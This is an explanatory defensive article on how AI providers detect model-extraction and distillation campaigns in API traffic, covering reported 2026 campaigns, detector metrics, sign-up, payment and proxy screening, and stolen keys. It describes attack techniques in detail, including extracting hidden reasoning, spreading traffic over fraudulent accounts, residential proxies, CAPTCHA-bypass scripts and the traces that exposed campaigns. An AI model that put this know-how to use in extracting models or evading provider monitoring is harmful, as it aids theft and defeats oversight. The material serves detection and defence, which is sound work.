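# Detecting model extraction and distillation campaigns in API traffic

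## How a model is copied through its API, and what the provider can see

Model extraction is copying an AI model's abilities by querying it, without its owner's permission. For large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the usual method is distillation, in which the copier collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. The copier can do this through a customer account, without breaking into the owner's computers. Companies that sell access to models therefore look for extraction, as they do for other misuse, in their records of who sent which requests and when.

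### Accounts, queries and students

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another over a network. APIs are the standard way for businesses to reach commercial AI models (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A customer opens an account, adds a means of payment and receives a key, a secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. Each request, or query, contains a prompt, which is the text, and sometimes the images or files, that the model responds to. The provider runs the model on its own machines, sends back the response and charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than a word. Anyone who has the key, including a thief, can spend on the account.

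The customer never receives the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, and Toner stresses that distillation cannot be used to steal them. Distillation gives the customer training material instead.

In distillation, the model that answers is the teacher and the model that learns is the student. The copier writes or gathers prompts that exercise some ability, such as repairing faulty code, sends them to the teacher, and keeps the good responses. The copier then trains the student on these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. At each point in a saved answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely. For a prompt x and a saved answer of tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the sum over t of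 −log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}), where p is the student's probability. After enough examples, the student answers that kind of prompt much as the teacher would. How closely the student matches the teacher depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power is available for training, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers.

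None of this is improper in itself. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models for research. A developer distilling its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations, which API users can't see. Extraction is distillation without permission, though definitions vary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) includes any systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, includes only extraction on behalf of foreign adversaries. The broader definition suits detection better because a provider usually finds suspicious traffic before it knows who is behind it.

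### What a copier collects

Copiers want a model's answers because good worked solutions to hard problems are slow and expensive to commission from people. The model's reasoning may be even more valuable. Current models write out their working before the final answer, and a student model trained on that working can learn how to reach an answer as well as what it should be. Providers therefore hide or summarise the working, and OpenAI calls the hidden record protected reasoning. Some evidence suggests that this precaution matters. For *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students that had the teacher model's exact reasoning outperformed those that had only summaries, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

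A copier can also have the teacher model grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A sum is easy to score, but some tasks need a very capable judge. CNAS gives the example of checking whether someone has converted an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact. In a grading query, the student wrote the long text and the teacher's response may be a single number, so a monitor that watches only for long answers would probably miss it. Copiers also ask the teacher to explain its grades, which reveals its criteria.

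Reinforcement learning also requires a large number of tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes laboratories that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks. Others have used Claude to remove errors and duplicates from data they already had before training on it.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps a competitor. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), call it the core of the named companies' development strategy. Toner, testifying five months earlier, thought it unlikely to be the primary reason that Chinese developers keep pace, and said that public information could not settle how much it contributes. A direct test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and CNAS points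 out that no outside analyst has the materials to do this. The answer affects how much a provider should spend on detection but has little bearing on how detection works.

### The provider's records

When a customer comes straight to the developer's own API, the developer can see nearly everything about the traffic:

- sign-up details, such as name, email address, organisation, billing address and the date the account opened;
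- the payment method, which several accounts may turn out to share;
- the network (IP) address behind each request, which gives a rough location and often shows whether the connection is a home, an office or a data centre;
- the device or client software, which typically identifies itself by name and version in each request;
- timing, meaning when requests arrive and how many run at once;
- token counts for prompts and responses;
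- the text of the prompts and responses, along with any reasoning the provider withheld.

A provider needs most of these to run the service and bill for it, and some useful checks don't require reading prompts. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that go immediately to maximum usage, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. The text is more sensitive, and whether the provider may keep it depends on the contract.

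### What goes missing on other routes

Many customers never deal with a model's developer because they use the model through a cloud platform run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A request for Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service, goes to Amazon. The cloud company then holds the full set of records, and the developer may have little or nothing. This is partly a selling point. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, a help page from Amazon's cloud business, says that Bedrock does not share this data. AWS's *Data retention* describes an exception for certain models, which require a setting that lets Bedrock keep the data and share it with the model's developer.

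Routing services such as OpenRouter also limit what a provider can see. They give application builders one connection to many models and choose among them by price or performance. A request can reach the model under the router's own credentials and network address, so the provider sees the router instead of the customer. A router may also spread one customer's queries over several companies' models, so no single company sees them all. Blocking routers is unattractive because they are ordinary businesses with ordinary customers.

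A proxy service is a reseller that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. Chinese operators, who serve users in places where US developers do not sell, call such a service a transfer station. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The provider's identity records for the fake accounts are therefore wrong, and its records for a stolen key identify the company it was stolen from. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some operators also save and sell their customers' exchanges, so a laboratory can train on a model's answers without querying it.

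The last gap comes from zero data retention, an arrangement honest customers ask for in which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses. An automatic filter can still check each request as it passes, but the provider can't later compare the text with another account's. Anthropic tried to close this gap for its strongest models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported in June 2026 that the company now required 30 days' retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on every platform, overriding existing zero-retention agreements. Enterprises objected, and by September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). From autumn 2026, Anthropic is phasing in a replacement that combines automated monitoring with the option to keep the monitoring data in cloud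 storage that the customer controls.

| Route to the model | Customer's identity and location | Volume and timing | Prompt and response text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Visible | Visible | Visible while retained |
| Cloud platform | Held by the cloud company | Held by the cloud company | Held by the cloud company, unless its terms allow sharing |
| Routing service | Often the router's own | Split across model hosts | Visible to whichever host answers |
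| Proxy service | False, stolen or bought | Mixed with other customers' | Visible to whichever host answers |
| Own API, zero retention | Visible | Visible | Passes through, not stored |

CNAS points out that a proxy service cannot hide the prompt from the company that runs the model, because the model has to process the prompt to respond. This is why so much research on detection starts from the text of queries.

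### Why one query proves so little

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt used in real extraction campaigns. It tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Many legitimate businesses might send a similar prompt. Anthropic recognised it as extraction because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

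The same holds for nearly every method of extraction. People ask models to explain their reasoning so they can check it, and software teams routinely have one model grade another's output. The Frontier Model Forum says that each technique it lists also has benign uses. A prompt built to make the model print its protected reasoning comes closest to an exception. It shows that the sender is trying to get the reasoning, but not why, since a curious user or a security tester might also try it once.

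So the evidence has to come from many queries together. A campaign, meaning a sustained and organised extraction effort, needs a high volume of queries and coverage of the ability it is trying to copy, and both leave traces over time. It usually also needs many accounts that look separate, which security researchers call Sybil accounts or, more plainly, colluding accounts. Each may look unremarkable until someone compares it with the others.

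### Measuring a detector

To compare queries by meaning, a detector commonly turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds long, that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two differently worded requests to sort a list in Python would have similar embeddings, while a request for a soup recipe would have a very different one. The detector then judges a set of queries together. This set, called a traffic window, might hold one account's queries for a week or a mixture from many accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) embeds the queries in a window and tests whether the window as a whole differs from past benign traffic, not whether any single query looks odd.

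Three figures describe how well such a detector performs. Suppose a provider sorts a week's traffic into 1,000 windows, one per customer, and 20 of them each contain a different campaign. The detector flags 18 of those 20 windows and 49 of the 980 windows without a campaign.

- The detection rate is the share of real campaigns that it flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5% of innocent windows.
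- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real campaigns: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Almost three in four flags therefore fall on innocent customers, even though the first two figures look respectable, and precision drops further as campaigns become rarer. If the 5% applied to requests instead of windows, an innocent customer who sent 1,000 requests in a week would collect about 50 flags. On live traffic, nobody knows the figure of 20, because the provider's count leaves out campaigns that escaped notice. Researchers measure detection rates on traffic they have assembled themselves, where they already know which requests belong to a campaign.

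### The order of work

A provider starts with simple checks on every customer and moves towards more demanding ones on a few. It first screens accounts at sign-up, at payment and on connection, before there is much traffic to judge. It then monitors the content of queries and how they arrive. The next step is linkage, which means using payment, device, network or timing records to show that accounts belong together. Where those records are missing or false, the provider may have to rely on the queries themselves. A person then reviews what the detectors have flagged and considers innocent explanations, such as a large company running a test suite. The provider responds only after this review, perhaps by asking for proof of identity, limiting the account or closing it.

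After responding to a campaign, the provider has to check what the response achieved, including whether it affected honest customers. Closing accounts does not necessarily end a campaign. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

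## Documented campaigns and the traces they left

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each described individual campaigns against their models in 2026. Extraction began earlier. The NSA, CISA and FBI date extraction by Chinese companies to late 2024 or before, and OpenAI had been raising the subject since early 2025. The 2026 accounts are more useful for building a detector because they give volumes, in some cases the number of accounts, and some of the evidence that exposed the campaigns.

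### The first disclosures, February 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, describes more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google judged from the breadth of the questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across many kinds of task. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The company did not say when the campaign took place, how many accounts it used or who ran it. It attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

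On 23 February, Anthropic reported three campaigns, which it attributed to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns generated over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gave no start or end dates, so outsiders cannot calculate a daily rate.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges, but it left the clearest signs of coordination. Its accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. These timing and payment records were more revealing than the volume of traffic. Anthropic interpreted the coordinated traffic as load balancing, which means spreading work over many accounts so that no single one becomes a bottleneck. Load balancing also makes each account look less busy, and Anthropic thought DeepSeek used it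 partly to avoid detection.

DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out reasoning step by step, grade answers against a rubric, and produce politically safe versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the rewritten questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Few other customers would have much use for such rewrites, so a request for them probably narrows the list of suspects more than a coding question would.

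Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, ran a campaign of over 3.4 million exchanges covering coding, data analysis, computer vision, tool use and the development of agents that operate a computer. In a later phase, it concentrated on Claude's reasoning. The company used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of varied types, which reached Claude by several routes, and Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to detect as a coordinated operation. A provider that compares each account only with others of its own type might see several small groups and miss the connection between them. The accounts were busy, though, averaging more than 3,400 exchanges each over the campaign if "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, compared with about 670 for the 24,000 accounts as a whole.

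MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, with over 13 million exchanges on agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic found this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A shift like that is a useful but ambiguous trace, because many honest customers also rush to try a new model. This is an example of benign coordination, the tendency of unconnected users to send similar queries at the same time. A campaign may be distinguishable by its tasks, since its accounts would be likely to move the same ones from the old model to the new one on the same day, while honest customers bring their own varied work. Anthropic does not say whether the shift helped it find the campaign or whether it was already watching.

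Anthropic drew general signs of distillation from the three cases: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is most valuable for training. The campaign Google reported only partly fits this description. Its prompts shared an aim but covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google treated that variety as evidence of what the senders wanted. A detector that looks only for narrow, concentrated traffic could therefore miss an attempt to copy a general ability such as reasoning.

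### Larger campaigns in the summer of 2026

By September, Anthropic had found further activity by seven Chinese laboratories. The largest campaign it had measured came from operators affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, more than nine times the combined total it had announced in February. The campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day if it ran for all 92 days of those months, and it peaked at nearly 3 million in a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

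The operators sought and obtained the protected reasoning of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Their tasks included software engineering, low-level kernel programming and long, multi-step agent tasks. Alibaba's software inserted the same prompt into each request and converted the saved results into examples for supervised fine-tuning. According to Anthropic, the results were used to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

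An unchanging passage in millions of requests is about the easiest trace to find. A provider can search all its customers' requests for the exact text without using embeddings or knowing which accounts are connected. The trace is also easy to remove, because a copier can have a model reword the passage for every request. Anthropic does not say whether the fixed prompt first exposed the campaign.

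The accounts were in two main pools. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from a household. After Anthropic's ban, this pool's traffic moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company with its own AI models. A group of linked accounts may therefore serve more than one campaign, and a provider that has linked them would still have to work out who made each request.

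Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, ran a much smaller operation against Claude Opus 4.8, rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the part of Zhipu's system that extracted and cleaned Claude's reasoning. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, most of them for cleaning material Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also used Claude to score and filter training data, write tasks with solutions and tests, and judge other models' outputs.

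Later, before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu targeted computer security skills. Its researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system. They collected solutions mainly from another US developer's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Each provider therefore saw only part of the activity. The other developer could see many security exercises, which a training course might also produce, while Anthropic could see only a customer grading solutions. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after its security safeguards degraded the results.

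One laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to obtain Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked. A run of failed attempts may therefore be an early warning, which a provider would miss if it recorded only successful extraction.

### OpenAI's campaign of July 2026

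On 30 September, OpenAI published its account of a campaign that targeted protected reasoning. OpenAI first observed activity in the first week of July. Johnson (2026) gives the fullest figures in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, a news report for the security outlet CyberScoop. Activity rose gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day.

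Over the two days in late July, users sent an average of four matching prompts each, too few for any volume limit to flag them. The similarity of the prompts linked the 4,000 users, and the rapid growth in their number was a further sign of a campaign. An employer that introduces a new AI tool might also produce a sudden crowd of similar users, but its staff would have no reason to seek protected reasoning.

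It is less clear how quickly OpenAI noticed. According to Johnson's article, the company first spotted low-level activity on 1 July, which would mean it watched the campaign for four weeks before stopping it. But OpenAI's own wording, "earliest observed activity", could also mean that it recognised the pattern later in the month, once there were more prompts to compare, and then found the first examples by searching its records.

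OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its controls on sign-up and infrastructure, and expanded its monitoring of network traffic. It also fixed the flaw that had exposed the reasoning. Because it believed that other companies' models had the same weakness, it shared information with the Frontier Model Forum and others. The bans continued on a larger scale. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that OpenAI said in November it was removing thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands.

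### Volume per account

The number of exchanges per account per day roughly indicates how conspicuous a campaign's average account was. For Alibaba's peak, 3,000,000 exchanges from 3,500 accounts come to about 860 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. For Zhipu, 770,609 exchanges from 273 accounts over ten days come to about 280 per account per day. The table covers the campaigns with enough published figures to calculate this rate. The Xiaomi and Moonshot rows concern campaigns that passed real users' requests to Claude.

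| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day between May and July 2026 | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one instance | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
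| OpenAI's July campaign | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 matching prompts | 4,000 users | About 2 |

The busiest campaign in the table averaged more than 400 times as many daily exchanges per account as the least busy. If a provider investigated every account that sent more than 500 exchanges in a day, it would investigate the average Alibaba account at the peak but not the average Zhipu account. To catch the average Moonshot account, it would have to lower the limit to five, which would also catch almost everyone who uses the model for work. Even 860 exchanges a day proves little about one account, because a coding agent calls the model again after each step, and a programmer who keeps one busy all day could plausibly generate hundreds of exchanges.

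The averages are also less certain than they look. Zhipu rotated its accounts, and if only a tenth of them were active on a given day, each active account sent about 2,800 exchanges. If the same 273 accounts sent all 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu, the average was about 1,100. The OpenAI figure counts only prompts that fitted the pattern, and the users may have sent others. A provider with the full records would do better to look at the distribution, since the average can be low even when a few accounts are very busy.

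A copier that sends less traffic through each account needs more accounts. At Zhipu's rate per account, Alibaba's peak traffic would have needed about 10,600 accounts, and at Moonshot's about 540,000. Each account needs an identity and a means of payment, so it becomes expensive to run a large campaign while keeping each account inconspicuous. This is one reason for a provider to make accounts harder to obtain, even when it can't recognise the bad ones.

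A copier may not need Alibaba's volume of exchanges. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, but it did not publish the number. If a few hundred thousand good answers are enough for one ability, the lower rows of the table matter as much as the top one. The table also leaves out any quieter campaigns that went undetected.

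### How the companies made their attributions

Linking accounts to a laboratory takes different evidence from linking them to one another. A shared payment card shows that the same operator probably controls several accounts, but that operator may be a proxy service with many clients. Alibaba's account pools also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that relied only on links between accounts could easily blame the wrong company.

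In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence by correlating IP addresses, infrastructure indicators and request metadata, which can include the name of the software that sent a prompt. Using this metadata, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic did not say which metadata fields it used or how close the matches were.

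The September cases suggest another source of evidence, because the laboratories' engineers also used Claude for their ordinary work. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs. Alibaba used Claude to build internal systems for developing models. Anthropic also knew that Zhipu's staff had moved to other models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards, which suggests that Anthropic had read discussions of the decision. From such code or conversations, a provider can learn what the answers are for, which it could only infer from traffic patterns. A provider can't count on finding this evidence, since a careful team would use a different model for its own engineering.

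OpenAI was more guarded. According to Johnson, it linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. The count of 15,000 suspicious users therefore doesn't show the size of Moonshot's campaign. Some of those users may have been unconnected to Moonshot but aware of the same weakness. Outside researchers also found the weakness and reported it to OpenAI in August.

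### What outsiders cannot check, and the replies

None of the three companies published the records behind its conclusions. Anthropic's September report lists web domains and a network address used by a fraudulent dating-app business, so that others can look for them, but it lists nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. OpenAI cited no technical evidence in its statement for naming Moonshot, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This is a fair reason, since a copier who learns which trace gave a campaign away can avoid leaving it again. But it means readers have to trust the provider, which is not neutral. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it named, and in February it cited their campaigns in support of US export controls on advanced chips.

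The missing records also limit what the figures can show about detectors. No company said how many accounts it had suspected and then cleared, so the false positive rate is unknown, and "high confidence" is not quantified. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and over 12.1 million for just 14 days in July. DeepSeek may have copied far more, Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, or both.

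Anthropic and OpenAI both named Moonshot and described it as seeking protected reasoning in the summer of 2026, which provides some corroboration. Two providers with separate records are less likely to both be wrong than one is to be wrong alone, but they exchange information about such campaigns, so their conclusions may not be fully independent. The joint US advisory names five of the seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report. How much that adds depends on whether the agencies had their own evidence.

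In July, US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The disclosures Anthropic and OpenAI published in September concern whether Moonshot collected answers and reasoning from their models. They do not settle how much those models contributed to Kimi K3.

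China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The US companies accept the point about the technique, but it does not answer the more specific charges of false identities, stolen payment cards and evasion of regional limits. The ministry's objection that those charges lack factual grounds is stronger, because the providers have not disclosed most of the facts. CyberScoop asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's account, but Johnson's article includes no reply.

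## Screening accounts at sign-up, payment and connection

Alibaba's operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies for their first pool of accounts. A provider can check for all three before an account has sent enough prompts to be judged by their content. Websites and shops have used similar checks for years against card thieves, bots and scrapers.

Almost every request to an API comes from software, so automation is very weak evidence of abuse there. Bot detectors on shopping sites try to separate software from people and treat the software as suspect. That approach is useful on the sign-up form or the chat website, where the provider expects a person. On the API, the provider needs to check whether the payment, address, software and volume fit the customer it thinks it has.

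### Email addresses and cards

A disposable email service provides an inbox that expires after a few minutes or days, long enough to click a confirmation link. An API provider can compare the address's domain with a list of these services. Such lists are always somewhat out of date, because an operator can cheaply register a new domain and create thousands of addresses on it. A burst of sign-ups from a newly registered domain is a better signal. Plenty of honest people also use disposable addresses to avoid marketing, so the address alone is weak evidence.

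Other sign-up checks have the same limits. Google reported in May 2026 that hackers it links to China had tried to use a publicly available script to register premium AI accounts. The script was meant to get past the CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) and the text-message check, confirm that the account worked and then cancel the subscription immediately. A cancellation within minutes can be a sign of such a script, though a cautious customer who wants only one month may do the same.

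The basic payment check is to count how many accounts use each card and how quickly new accounts are added to it. Card processors can give the provider a code that stays the same each time a card is used, so the provider can count without storing card numbers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that similar registration and payment details across accounts are among the signs in the US agencies' advisory. A university laboratory that pays for 30 researchers' accounts with one card would show the same pattern.

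Virtual cards make the simple count unreliable, because a bank or payment company can issue many card numbers on one underlying account and each number looks like a different card. The provider can still see the billing name and address, and can identify the issuer from the first digits of the card number. Hundreds of new accounts in a day with cards from one small issuer would be worth checking. However, companies also give employees virtual cards to control expenses, so an honest employer could produce the same burst.

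A stolen card may pass every check until its owner notices the charge. The dispute may then take weeks to reach the provider, while Zhipu's extraction run in June lasted only ten days. Late disputes still show which past accounts used stolen cards, so the provider can test its screening rules on those accounts.

Some operators barely need payment cards. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes resellers that use bots to register fake accounts and pool the free credits that come with them. One reseller built its service on $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business and had nearly 900 active users. Amazon issued those credits and held the sign-up records, so the model's developer had little to screen.

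### Residential proxies

Many websites score visitors by the reputation of their IP address. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works. They bought traffic from 20 services that advertised realistic visitors and sent each service to its own version of a test website, so they knew every visit came from a bot. Between September and November 2023 they recorded 507,080 requests. A commercial list of bad IP addresses covered only 15.86%. Public lists of suspect networks, which include cloud companies, covered 82.54%, but an API provider could hardly use those lists, because its honest customers run their servers in the same data centres.

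Residential proxies get around such lists by routing traffic through a household's connection. Some households knowingly rent theirs out, while others have installed an app with an unclear consent screen or an unwanted program that turns their device into a proxy, as *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) explains. The address usually has a good reputation because it also carries the household's ordinary browsing. *Free Proxies Unmasked* (2024) cites earlier research that found bot owners particularly interested in residential addresses for this reason. Scraping bots increasingly use them to get past commercial defences, according to work reviewed in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026).

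An API provider can spot residential proxies more easily than a shopping website can. Shoppers normally connect from home, but a supposed software company that sends its traffic from 300 homes looks odd. The obvious innocent explanation is remote staff, but each employee would normally keep the same home IP address for months, while a proxy network may change addresses every few minutes.

Timing can also expose a proxy. To open a secure connection, two computers first establish a basic link and then agree on encryption. With a typical residential proxy, the household device responds in the first step and the operator's distant computer responds in the second. If the first reply takes 20 milliseconds and the second takes 250, a proxy is probably relaying the connection. Company web proxies can cause the same gap, and an operator can remove it by handling the encryption on the household device.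 An ordinary virtual private network (VPN) usually passes both steps through to the user's machine, so this test is less likely than an address check to flag VPN users.

*Shining Light into the Tunnel* reports machine-learning classifiers that recognise proxy traffic early and with high precision. The classifiers use the household device's traffic with both the website and the proxy company. An AI provider sees only the traffic between the device and the website, so an internet service provider is better placed to use the full method.

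Address checks also fail when a university or mobile network puts thousands of users behind a handful of addresses, which can look like a farm of fake accounts. Real users' accounts would differ in age, payment method and pattern of use, so the provider should look at those before counting a shared address against anyone.

### Client and connection fingerprints

A fingerprint is a set of technical details that together identify a piece of software or a device. When a program opens a secure connection, it first sends an unencrypted list of the encryption methods and options it supports. The list's contents and order depend on the software, and a widely used tool called JA4 condenses them into a short code. A script on a web page can also collect the screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and dozens of other details from the browser.

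Bots can change these details, but changing them all consistently is hard. Venugopalan and colleagues found 83 screen resolutions among visitors that claimed to be iPhones, although real iPhones had only 12. When one service sold European traffic, 99.83% of its requests had European IP addresses, but only 56% had browsers set to a European time zone.

The researchers also ran two commercial bot detectors on the test site. DataDome caught 55.44% of the requests and BotD caught 47.07%, although the companies advertised accuracy of 99% and 99.5%. The advertised and measured figures could both be right, because ordinary traffic includes many visitors who are easy to classify, while this traffic came from sellers who promised to avoid detection. A provider facing an organised campaign should expect results closer to the measured ones.

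BotD missed every request from three of the services, while DataDome caught roughly 80% to 90% of the same traffic. Two other services got more than 80% of their requests past both detectors. Adding rules that flag contradictory details reduced the traffic that escaped DataDome by 48.11% and the traffic that escaped BotD by 44.95%. By those figures, DataDome with the rules would catch about 77% of the bots and BotD about 71%.

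The same rules wrongly flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests from students, or about 70 requests. The researchers thought some students had probably been experimenting with tools that disguise a browser. The students all came from one university, so the rate may differ for the public. If it were the same, a provider with a million honest new customers would wrongly flag about 32,000 of them.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent tests of six web agents, which are bots that use language models to operate a browser. Between January and May 2026, the researchers sent these agents and older scraping tools to websites with various defences. Some agents got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free protections. But when the researchers combined details from the network connection, the request headers and the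 browser, they could distinguish every agent from human visitors and from the other agents, and features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to identify.

That is encouraging for a provider that screens its sign-up page, but the risk of false positives is uncertain because Fayolle and colleagues took their baseline of human traffic from their own machines, which cannot represent the variety of devices real customers use. Operators can also disguise themselves better than a scraper does by default. Google has seen them use anti-detect browsers, which give each fake account a separate and believable set of device details.

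Much less of this method works on API traffic. No browser is involved, so the provider gets no screen size, fonts or browser time zone. It sees the opening of the encrypted connection and the request's headers, but these will look identical for thousands of honest customers who use the same programming library. Contradictions are still informative. If a header names the provider's official Python library but the connection looks like a program written in another language, other software is probably passing the request along. That software could be a proxy service, or a gateway that an honest company uses to manage its employees' requests.

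Resellers can also hide user metadata. NSA, CISA and FBI say that third-party aggregators do this automatically, and SecureWorld's account of their advisory describes centralised systems that remove the metadata from requests. Google suggests that providers learn to recognise these aggregators' network infrastructure, which is more realistic than identifying the people behind them.

### Impossible locations

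Banks and email services look for impossible travel, which is when the same account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. If a login from London is followed an hour later by one from Singapore, almost 11,000 kilometres away, two people may be sharing the account or someone may have stolen it. An honest VPN user can trigger the same alert by choosing a server in Singapore.

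The check makes sense for a person logging in to a website, but not for an API key. A company may run copies of its software in Virginia and Frankfurt that use the same key within the same second. Simultaneous use from many locations is harder to explain on a personal subscription. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the advisory lists shared accounts that log in from multiple IP addresses and with different client software.

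Location checks won't find an operator who chooses proxies carefully. Anthropic reported that most of the fraudulent accounts in Moonshot's relay network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If each account keeps to one plausible location, its connections won't show impossible travel.

### Stolen keys and accounts

A stolen API key bypasses sign-up screening because the account belongs to a real company with a real card and perhaps years of normal use. One criminal Anthropic investigated downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Some password-stealing malware now targets the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text, according to a SecurityBrief US report on Google's research.

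Thieves sell the AI credentials they steal, and SecurityBrief US reports that average prices more than doubled in 2026. In one large campaign, sellers offered stolen access at 40 to 60 percent below the retail price, according to Techzine. A laboratory that buys cheap access through a proxy service may therefore be using keys that someone else stole.

The provider looks for stolen keys by comparing each account's current activity with its past activity. Suppose a small retailer has used one model from one cloud region during business hours for a year. On Sunday night, requests made with its key start arriving from a new network, for a more expensive model, with different client software and at 50 times the usual volume. A new product or a move to another host could explain any one of these changes, but the combination is a good reason to contact the customer, who can usually confirm whether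 the activity is theirs.

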